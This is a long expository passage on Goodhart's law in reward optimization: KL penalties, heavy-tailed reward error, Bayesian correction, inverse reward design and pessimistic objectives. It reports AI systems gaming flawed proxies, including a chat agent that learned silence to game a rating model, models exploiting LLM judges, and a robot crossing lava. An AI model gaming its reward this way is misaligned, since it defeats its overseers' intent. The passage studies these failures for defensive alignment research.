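Slightly different probabilities can make the policy's average score grow without limit while the divergence still goes to zero. If V is light-tailed, its average then ends up no higher than under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can reproduce any distribution over finished texts. Increasing β does not help, because Z is infinite for every β when the score is heavy-tailed, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

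The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. An output with a reference probability of one in a trillion will not turn up in a feasible number of samples, so trial-and-error training would have to reach it through less extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely grow together, which could allow V to grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target. In their toy model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severely. Once the average score is large, the easiest way to raise it further at a fixed divergence is to exploit the proxy more severely and let the quality of ordinary answers fall.

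A designer can avoid the problem by clipping the reward to make it bounded. This is harmless if extreme scores are meaningless. But financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a clipped reward would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Light-tailed and independent error

By contrast, optimizing U raises the average of V if X is independent of V under the reference policy and has a thin enough tail. Since U = V + X, exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the optimal policy reweights true value and error separately. The average of V is then the same as if the designer had optimized V directly with the same β. If V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises this average without limit.

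If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum raises the average of each by 1/β, with a divergence of 1/β² nats. With β = 0.5, both rise by 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. Optimizing V directly would achieve the same gain in V with a divergence of 2 nats. Half the divergence from the reference policy is therefore wasted on raising X, but it never becomes harmful.

Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed error in general, but their derivation requires tails thinner than those of every exponential distribution. For example, an exponentially distributed error with a mean of one counts as light-tailed, yet the penalized objective has no maximum when β is one or less.

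The same division appears without a KL penalty. Suppose an agent picks at random among the options whose U exceeds a threshold, and V is an independent standard normal. If the error has the 1/t³ tail from the table, the selected options have an average V of about 0.1 at a threshold of 30 and about 0.01 at a threshold of 300. Nearly all of them pass because their error is huge, and the error carries no information about V. If the error is instead normal with a standard deviation of one, the average V at a threshold of 30 is about 15.

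El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume independence and ask how strongly one can select on a proxy before further selection stops helping. They first take V to be uniform between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average V rises with selection and then levels off. With power-law error, it rises, then falls back to its starting value and stays there.

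Their results also show that the correlation between U and V is not enough to determine how selective one can safely be. With power-law error and a correlation of 0.99, their rule of thumb is to select no fewer than the top 14% of options. At a correlation of 0.9, this minimum rises to about 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If V and X are both normal, however, a correlation of 0.99 leaves a useful relation between U and V until selection reaches roughly the top one in 50 billion. Heavy-tailed error is also harmless when V has an even heavier tail, because the most extreme scores then come mostly from extreme true values.

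### Real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 2. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could fit either a light or a heavy tail.

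Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with a method that attackers use to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026 at a divergence of 13.35 nats. Sampling at random from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 ordinary texts would raise the average far more at about the same divergence.

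This is moderately good evidence that a KL penalty does not fail because of heavy-tailed errors in these two models. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of V, stronger optimization should never lower true quality, but Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that it does. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on V.

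If U and V are jointly normal, dependence alone does not explain the puzzle. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the average V of selected options then changes in proportion to the threshold. The change has the same sign as the correlation between U and V under the reference policy, which a designer can check. A proxy that works on ordinary outputs would therefore keep working on extreme ones. For true value to rise and then fall, the relation between U and V has to change in the tail.

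Kwa and colleagues give an example with an unbiased proxy. V has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. About one option in 800 is an ordinary one that a lucky error lifts above U = 6, but only one in a billion gets there on merit. As the threshold rises, the average V of the selected options approaches 1, although V has no upper limit. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but among the options with noisy scores, those with V near 1 need the smallest errors.)

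El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V. A designer who checked the proxy for bias and spread would find nothing wrong. But the error's tail is thickest for the worst options, and selection drives the average V to minus infinity. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, options of low value tend to have large errors, and selection pushes V towards its minimum. V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a low value. When error and value are dependent, measuring the tail of the error is therefore not enough to predict how selection will affect V.

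### Penalizing extreme ratios

One remedy for heavy tails is to replace KL with a measure that increases more when a few options become vastly more likely. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π(a)/π₀(a), whereas Rényi divergences of higher order average powers of the ratio before taking a logarithm. For the policy that raises a one-in-a-trillion chance to 0.1%, the order-two version, which is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, is about 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and a quantilizer caps that ratio.

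Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the average proxy score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one not used in training. To make the tails heavy, they raised the training scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves their order but stretches the extremes. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

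Part of this stability may come from keeping the policy closer to the trusted one. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher-order penalty is at least as large at the same β. The heavy tails were also artificial, and Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### When the trusted policy is itself a model

The reference policy for a language model is a neural network that imitates human writing, and it can give some probability to behaviour that people would never show. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitator makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, which mostly prevents it from missing what the demonstrator does. Suppose an engineer never deletes the company's backups, but the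 imitator does so with probability one in 1,000. The engineer's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Given an event that has never happened, every hypothesis has a variant in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until the event occurs and then pursues the highest possible U. The variant predicted all past behaviour as well as the original hypothesis did, so it has less weight only because its program is longer.

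Suppose, for illustration, that the addition takes 20 bits. The imitator then gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, so an agent can make the switch at a divergence of at most about 14 nats. Continuing the new behaviour afterwards adds nothing to this bound, however long the agent acts. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The total divergence that is safe therefore hardly increases as the imitator improves.

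KL is still a better choice than some other distances. If a designer instead limits total variation distance, which measures the total probability that a policy moves between options, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed proxy, even with a perfect reference policy. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability, but an open-minded imitator gives zero probability to very few actions.

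To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when a second model rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence once the pattern had begun. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

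GPT-3.5 rated transcripts from Mixtral's untrained teacher above those from the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above those from the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt behaviour that the reference policy shows in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference policy that models it. Longer conversations spread the same total budget over more tokens, yet the silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low divergence per token is poor evidence of normal behaviour.

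The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch, with only a small KL penalty, to a simple pattern that its reference policy would then continue. It does not show that the best strategies are simple, which the theorem also relies on, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. There were only seven runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

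Their proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, similar to the pessimistic agent Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and another gives them 70%, 10% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses 70%, 10% and 0%, and asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, no action gets a higher probability than the demonstrator would give it. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second.

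The designer can make it as likely as desired that the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set by including less probable hypotheses. This leads to more requests for help, though they become rarer over time. Computing the imitator exactly is infeasible, and nobody has a good approximation. An ensemble of imitators might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. Like a quantilizer based on human behaviour, the method also limits how far an agent can surpass people.

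Learned references can fail in the opposite direction too. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network references to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks concentrated almost all their probability around a single action, often a poor one. When the agent's policy and the reference are both normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the squared distance between their means divided by twice the reference's variance. For a distance of one, this term is 0.5 if the reference has a standard deviation of 1, and 5,000 if it has one of 0.01. The penalty therefore pulled the agent hardest towards the reference where the reference had the least data to learn from. Training improved when Rudner and colleagues used a reference whose uncertainty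 grows with distance from the data.

### Current practice

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models use KL penalties. Training recipes in research have since become more varied, though they do not show what the companies with the largest models do. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the original GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training models to reason, included a KL penalty, and that the penalty remains the default in popular software. But *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several works that remove it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason in long chains of steps naturally moves away from its starting point.

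Such training often computes the reward by checking the final answer, which leaves fewer errors to guard against than a learned judge does. *Euston* (2026) rewards a model for correctly labelling mathematical statements as true or false, with a β of only 0.001. Taken literally, the formula for the optimum then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restricts the final policy.

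Removing the penalty has drawbacks even when the reward is reliable. In experiments on models that handle images and text, *APO* (2025) found that training without it was faster and led to higher reasoning scores, but the model forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general tests. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty to stabilize training and preserve variety in the model's answers. It also periodically resets the reference policy to a recent copy of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and progress stalls. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference, to keep a reward for short answers from making the model abruptly stop reasoning.

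Updating the reference policy during training limits how fast the policy changes but sets no firm limit on the total change. For example, if a policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, shifting its mean by d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2, so ten shifts of one nat each in the same direction produce a divergence of 100 nats from the original reference. Resetting the reference to a newer model makes sense if the designer has checked that model, but a high proxy score does not count as a check.

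Even a fixed reference policy may do little to stop a model from exploiting a flawed judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit the judge that scored them. Exploitation, as measured by a stronger judge, remained similar with KL penalties weighted from 0.001 to 0.1. *ARMOR* (2026) points to one reason. The usual penalty discourages outputs that are rare under the reference, but a model can abandon most of its valid ways of reasoning and concentrate on a few common shortcuts without diverging much from the reference.

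*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty greatly improved a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimates, the policy did better without the penalty.

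## Averaging over possible targets

Unlike a KL penalty, a Bayesian approach uses what the designer knows about where the proxy is accurate. On this view, proxies fail because the agent optimizes a single guess at the target and ignores how the guess might be wrong. The agent should instead keep a probability distribution over possible true targets and choose the option with the highest expected value under it.

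### Correcting a noisy score

Suppose that before seeing any score, the agent assigns an option's value V a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. This is its prior. The score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When the agent sees a score u, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each value v by the density of the error u − v that would explain the score. The result, called the posterior, is proportional to

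exp(−v²/2 − (u − v)²/(2σ²)).

As a function of v, this is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives −v + (u − v)/σ² = 0, and therefore

mean V given u = u/(1 + σ²).

A score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 becomes 3/5 = 0.6, while a score of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the prior mean, and noisy scores more strongly.

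If all options have the same prior and the same error spread, shrinkage corrects the value the agent expects but doesn't change which option it chooses. With a hundred such options and σ = 1, the highest score averages 3.55, and the option with that score is worth 1.77 on average, or half the score, as the formula predicts.

Smith and Winkler proposed this correction for the optimizer's curse. To prove that it works, let m(a) be the posterior mean of option a given all the scores, and let k be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once the agent has the scores, k is fixed, and the expected value of V(k) is m(k) by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer (2019)* adds that no other rule makes better choices in expectation. If another rule picks option j from the same scores, the expected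 advantage of k is m(k) − m(j), which is never negative.

Both results require the right prior and the right error model. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which someone must choose one of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. In the commenter's simulation, each of these nine boxes held 45 coins. Under a normal prior centred on 45 with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to about 49, and the chooser correctly takes the box marked 50. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the estimate shrinks only to 54, and the chooser takes the wrong box.

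The proof also covers very wide priors, which hardly shrink the scores at all. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that if such a prior is correct, the true values are far apart, and errors seldom change which option comes first. The agent expects too much when its prior is wider than the true distribution. If the agent with a hundred options assumes that V has a standard deviation of three, it expects 3.19 from the winner and still gets 1.77.

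Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. Part of the answer is a hierarchical prior, which treats the centre of the true values as unknown and estimates it partly from the scores. The spread of the true values is harder to estimate, because the scores alone do not show how much of their variance is error. If the scores have a variance of 2, for example, we can infer that the true values have a variance of 1 only if we know that the errors do too.

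The error model must also include errors that options share. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler, two equally good options each have an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, it is too high only half the time, and there is no average disappointment to correct. Plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same guess at how much oil it holds are closer to the case where the errors agree.

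### Extreme scores under heavy-tailed error

With normal error, a higher score always means a higher expected value, but this no longer holds if the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out like the 1/t³ power law of the previous section. The table compares this error with a normal error that has the same standard deviation, 1.73.

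| Score | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

A score of 30 could come from a value of 0 and an error of 30, or from a value of 2 and an error of 28. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 28 is 1.3 times as likely as an error of 30, but a value of 2 is about one-seventh as likely as a value of 0. The agent should therefore attribute nearly the whole score to error. The expected value peaks at about 1.0 for scores slightly above 3, so an agent that maximizes expected value will choose a score of 3 over a score of 30 without needing to be given a cut-off.

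An agent that wrongly assumes normal error will take the score of 100 instead. The mistake is easy to make, because only about one in 470 heavy-tailed errors is larger than 10 in either direction.

### Inverse reward design

Shrinkage requires an estimate of the error spread for each option, which designers rarely have. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the uncertainty from the situations the designer had in mind. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks only of lawns and dirt paths, so her function does not penalize lava. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

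Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment, which is the one she designed it for. For each candidate true reward V, Bayes' rule then gives

P(V | U) ∝ P(V) × exp(β V̄(U)) / Σ exp(β V̄(U′)).

Here V̄(U) is the average reward, according to V, of the behaviour that proxy U produces in the training environment. The sum runs over every proxy U′ the designer could have written, and it keeps a candidate V from looking likely merely because it rewards everything. The constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies and is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

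Suppose the robot can go around a lawn in ten steps, or across it in six steps, three of them on grass. Each step costs 1. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot around or one that sends it across, and she writes the first. If she minds each grass cell as much as three extra steps, the route around is worth −10 and the route across −15. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −10 and −6. With β = 0.5, the probability that she writes this proxy is 92% if she minds grass and 12% if she doesn't. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she minds grass rises to 89%.

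Alice's proxy gives the agent no information about the reward for lava. The training environment contains no lava, so changing that reward changes neither the numerator nor any term of the sum. As long as the prior treats the reward for lava as independent of the other rewards, its posterior equals its prior, however carefully Alice chose her numbers. The agent's uncertainty is therefore narrow in the situations she considered and wide elsewhere.

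Wide uncertainty about the reward function does not by itself make an expected-value maximizer careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward is the same as maximizing the mean of the candidate reward functions. Suppose a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing one saves two steps. The mean is zero, so the robot crosses. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. Under that function, crossing loses 10 points and the detour loses only 2.

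They tested this combination on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the easier versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. In one of these, two sensors agreed during training, but at test time one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In the harder versions, the robot observed only 50 numbers for each cell. Alice either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or attached rewards to the output of a terrain classifier.

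The robot that combined inference with caution entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. Both did worse with the classifier, which had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the inference, because the researchers did not test a robot that used the posterior without caution. They had also chosen the planning method that did best in a preliminary comparison of several. It measured rewards relative to typical behaviour in the training environment, and they suspect it did well because the test maps resembled the training maps.

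The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will matter more than avoiding them. As formulated in *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)*, the inference also requires the agent to know in advance which proxies the designer could have chosen and how each leads to behaviour.

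### Armstrong's case for expected value

The robot in the lava example would also have taken the detour under plain expected value if its prior had made unknown terrain bad on average. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues more generally that expected-value maximization can be cautious enough without a separate worst-case rule if the distribution includes what people know about their values.

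*All I know is Goodhart* (2019) begins with an agent whose beliefs about the proxy's errors are symmetric, so that every pattern of errors is as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel, so the agent maximizes the proxy. But people who worry about Goodhart's law do not have symmetric beliefs. In Armstrong's example, the true target is the number of nails a factory makes, and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. The opposite error would make the true target twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want.

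People expect that maximizing the proxy will turn out worse than some default policy. Let π₀ be the default and π* the policy that maximizes the proxy. If V(π₀) > V(π*), then substituting V = U − X gives

X(π*) − X(π₀) > U(π*) − U(π₀).

The error must rise by more than the score, so the agent can discard every candidate target that doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the score rises by 10, and the agent initially models the rise in error as normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The expected gain in V is then 10. Once the agent discards the targets for which the error rises by 10 or less, the expected rise in error is about 15.3, so the agent expects V to fall by about 5.3 and rejects π*.

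A commenter objected that the agent will find a different policy with a very high score. Suppose a second policy raises the score by 9, and the agent's initial distribution for its rise in error has the same mean and spread as for the first policy. If the two rises in error have a correlation of 0.9, the agent expects to lose 4.7 from the second policy and avoids it. If the correlation is 0.5, it expects to gain 1.4 and adopts the policy. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information cannot do much.

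*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives the agent more information. People care about five known variables and 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each variable has diminishing returns, rising to roughly the square root of the amount invested. An agent that values only the five known variables puts 200 into each, raising them to about 14, and ignores the rest. If it instead maximizes the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, the square-root rule implies that it spends a third of the budget on the five and two thirds on the 1,000. The known variables then reach about 8.2 and the others about 0.8. Without diminishing returns, the whole budget would still go to the known variables, because each of the others has only a 10% chance of mattering.

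Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain variables much harder to raise. An agent that maximizes the expected average nearly abandons them, although people probably care about some of them. If people think that losing any one thing they value would ruin the outcome, they can define the true target as the lowest of the 105 variables. The agent still maximizes an expected value, but now it has a reason to raise every variable. When only a few are hard to raise, it mostly leaves those low and risks that one of them matters. When 40 are hard to raise, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the agent has to raise them all.

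In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong compares averaging over candidate utility functions with taking their minimum. Suppose one of ten variables is necessary, meaning that the outcome loses its ordinary value if that variable falls below zero, but the agent doesn't know which one. Letting one variable fall below zero lowers expected value by 10%, so an expected-value maximizer does it for a gain of more than about 11% elsewhere. An agent that maximizes the minimum would not let any of them fall below zero, whatever the gain. But once a necessary variable is negative, that agent would give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing it.

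Armstrong argues in general that any good reason for using a minimum is itself information about what could go wrong and how bad it would be. A designer can add this information to the distribution and weigh the risk against other goals. Armstrong acknowledges that he has not fully proved this. One commenter points out an exception when an opponent chooses which variables matter, as an enemy does when laying mines. Preparing for the worst placement may then be the right strategy.

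### Is the true target among the candidates?

Armstrong accepts that the method fails if the list of variables is incomplete. If a target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will make an agent protect happiness. Putting a necessary variable among those the agent may trade away is just as dangerous. Errors in the number of variables that matter do less harm, because they only rescale parts of the utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about their prior. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a linear function of those values probably could not represent Alice's true reward.

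Averaging may give the true target little protection even when it is among the candidates. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski argues that a mixture of imperfect targets is another imperfect target, which may withstand more optimization but could still fail. Suppose every candidate ranges from 0 to 1, and the true one has probability p. An option that scores 0 on the true target and 1 on all the others has an expected value of 1 − p, while the reverse has an expected value of p. If p is below one half, the agent prefers the option that scores 0 on the true target.

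In an example from the discussion under Demski's post, an agent gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. Suppose it has material for 100 of either, or for 40 objects that count as both. Making only paperclips has an expected value of 50 and making the dual-purpose objects has one of 40, so the agent gambles on one goal. It would hedge only if it could make more than 50 of the dual-purpose objects.

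Armstrong replied that this happens only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If the value of each goal is the square root of the number of objects, making 50 of each has an expected value of 7.1, compared with 5 for making 100 of one kind, so the agent divides its material. But diminishing returns protect a target only in proportion to its probability. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the less likely goal gets about 0.01% of the material and reaches about 1% of its highest possible value. A utility that falls more steeply when a goal gets little material would protect the less likely goal better, if the designer knows that the true utility has this shape.

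Demski suggested that plausible candidate targets may overlap because they all have to fit the same evidence about people. This overlap would make it hard to satisfy most of them while ruining the true one, but he was not sure it would be enough. He also doubted that representing uncertainty can justify unlimited optimization, and he liked that a quantilizer optimizes harder only as its designer becomes more certain.

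### Whose units?

Expected value also depends on the scale of each candidate utility function. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but in a mixture it has the same effect as multiplying the function's odds by ten. If the agent with equal probabilities counts paperclips singly and staples in boxes of 1,000, it makes only paperclips. *All I know is Goodhart* fixes the scale of each function in advance because the difference between a proxy and a true target has no definite meaning otherwise.

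A designer could rescale every candidate target to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. The comparison between targets would then depend on which outcomes the agent can reach. If a new technology makes a hundred times as many staples possible, each staple counts for a hundredth as much as before, even though the evidence about the true target hasn't changed.

Adding a constant to one candidate does not affect expected-value choices, because it changes every option's expected value by the same amount, but it can affect worst-case choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the designer sets the value of one action to zero under every candidate, a worst-case planner chooses that action unless the alternative has a higher value under every candidate. They therefore had to choose a reference point, such as the robot's starting position or its behaviour in training, and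 the choice substantially affected their results.

### False certainty

Bayesian updating can make an agent nearly certain of a wrong target when none of its candidates is right. Suppose people choose the greener of two routes 60% of the time. One candidate predicts 60% and another predicts 50%, and both are wrong about situations nobody has yet encountered. After 1,000 typical choices, the odds favour the better predictor by about 500 million to one. That candidate has only been shown to fit ordinary choices better, but the agent now has almost no uncertainty left to restrain it in a new situation.

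Inverse reward design has a similar weakness in β, which acts roughly like the number of times the designer has demonstrated the behaviour that her proxy produces. In the lawn example, raising β from 0.5 to 2 raises the probability that Alice minds grass from 89% to 99.97%, with no new evidence. The model also treats a designer's errors as independent, so a mistake she repeats in every proxy would seem to be confirmed each time.

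Demski recommends calibrated learning, which requires the agent's estimates to have no systematic bias that it could have corrected from experience. An agent that has often seen options turn out worse than their high scores suggested should learn to discount such scores. This helps with ordinary selection effects but offers little protection at extreme values the agent has rarely encountered. A designer can also start with more candidate targets, so that the true one is more likely to be among them. But the probabilities must add up to one, so each added candidate leaves less probability for those already listed, including the true target if it is one of them.

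## Pessimistic objectives: optimizing against a bad case

An agent that doubts its own probabilities can score each option below its expected value. Suppose it has ten equally credible estimates of an option's value. Eight are 2 and two are −2, so the expected value is 1.2. An expected-value maximizer would choose this option over a safe one worth exactly 1. This choice is better if the low estimates are right 20% of the time, as the agent believes, but worse if they are right more than 25% of the time. An agent that takes the safe option gives up 0.2 on average if its probabilities are correct, but has some protection if they are wrong.

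People may also be pessimistic because losses matter more to them than gains. A visitor with one evening in a city might accept an ordinary dinner to avoid a small risk of food poisoning, even if they fully trust the risk estimate.

### An adversary who pays to change the odds

*A Unifying Lens* derives a pessimistic score from an imaginary adversary. In this theoretical paper, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. Let p be the agent's distribution over the reward r of one option. The adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The robust score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

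minimum over Q of [mean of r under Q + β KL(Q‖p)].

To solve this, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/C. Writing out the logarithms shows that the total equals β KL(Q‖Q*) − β ln C for every Q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so the adversary chooses Q* and the score is

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The table applies this formula to the ten estimates, whose variance is 2.56. The last column subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean instead.

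| β | Adversary's weight on −2 | Exact score | 1.2 − 2.56/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 10, the option still scores higher than the safe one, which is worth 1. At β = 0.25, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on −2. That shift takes ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the penalty for it is 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.40, which raises the score from −2 to −1.60.

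The same formula also describes an agent that trusts its distribution but dislikes losses. If its utility for a reward r is −exp(−r/β), then the robust score is the certain reward it would accept in place of the gamble. At β = 1, each additional point lost lowers its utility by 2.7 times as much as the one before. An observer could not tell from this agent's choices whether it doubts its probabilities or cares more about losses.

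### Three rules and what they assume

Researchers who combine several reward models have mostly used one of three rules: the mean of the scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from the robust score. As β grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. In between, the score is a series that begins

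mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low values. If p is normal, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance rule is exact.

Using the mean amounts to trusting the agent's probabilities, while using the minimum ignores them, since one low estimate in ten then has the same effect as nine. The variance rule assumes that the uncertainty is symmetric and roughly bell-shaped, but the ten estimates have a long tail on the low side. At β = 2 and β = 1, the rule misses this tail and is not pessimistic enough. At β = 0.25, it gives −3.92, which is lower than any of the estimates.

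Now suppose that eight estimates are 0.4 and two are 4.4. The mean is still 1.2 and the variance is still 2.56, so at β = 1 the variance rule gives −0.08 again, even though the outlying minority of estimates is now unusually high instead of unusually low. The exact score rises from −0.46 to 0.62.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as a default when there are only a few estimates. With five draws from a normal distribution, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value, and the later terms are even harder to estimate. With small samples, the exact formula also tends to give too high a result, because a sample often misses the worst values, and a single low estimate can dominate it when β is small.

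If the distribution has a heavy tail of low values, the exact score is minus infinity for every β, however rare those values are. In that case, Hahami and colleagues suggest a rule based on quantiles, such as the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. For the original ten estimates, the worst 20% average −2 and the worst 40% average 0.

None of these rules helps if every estimate is too high. The adversary can shift weight among values that have positive probability under p, but the penalty for adding a value with zero probability is infinite. The robust score therefore protects against wrong probabilities only among the possibilities the agent has included.

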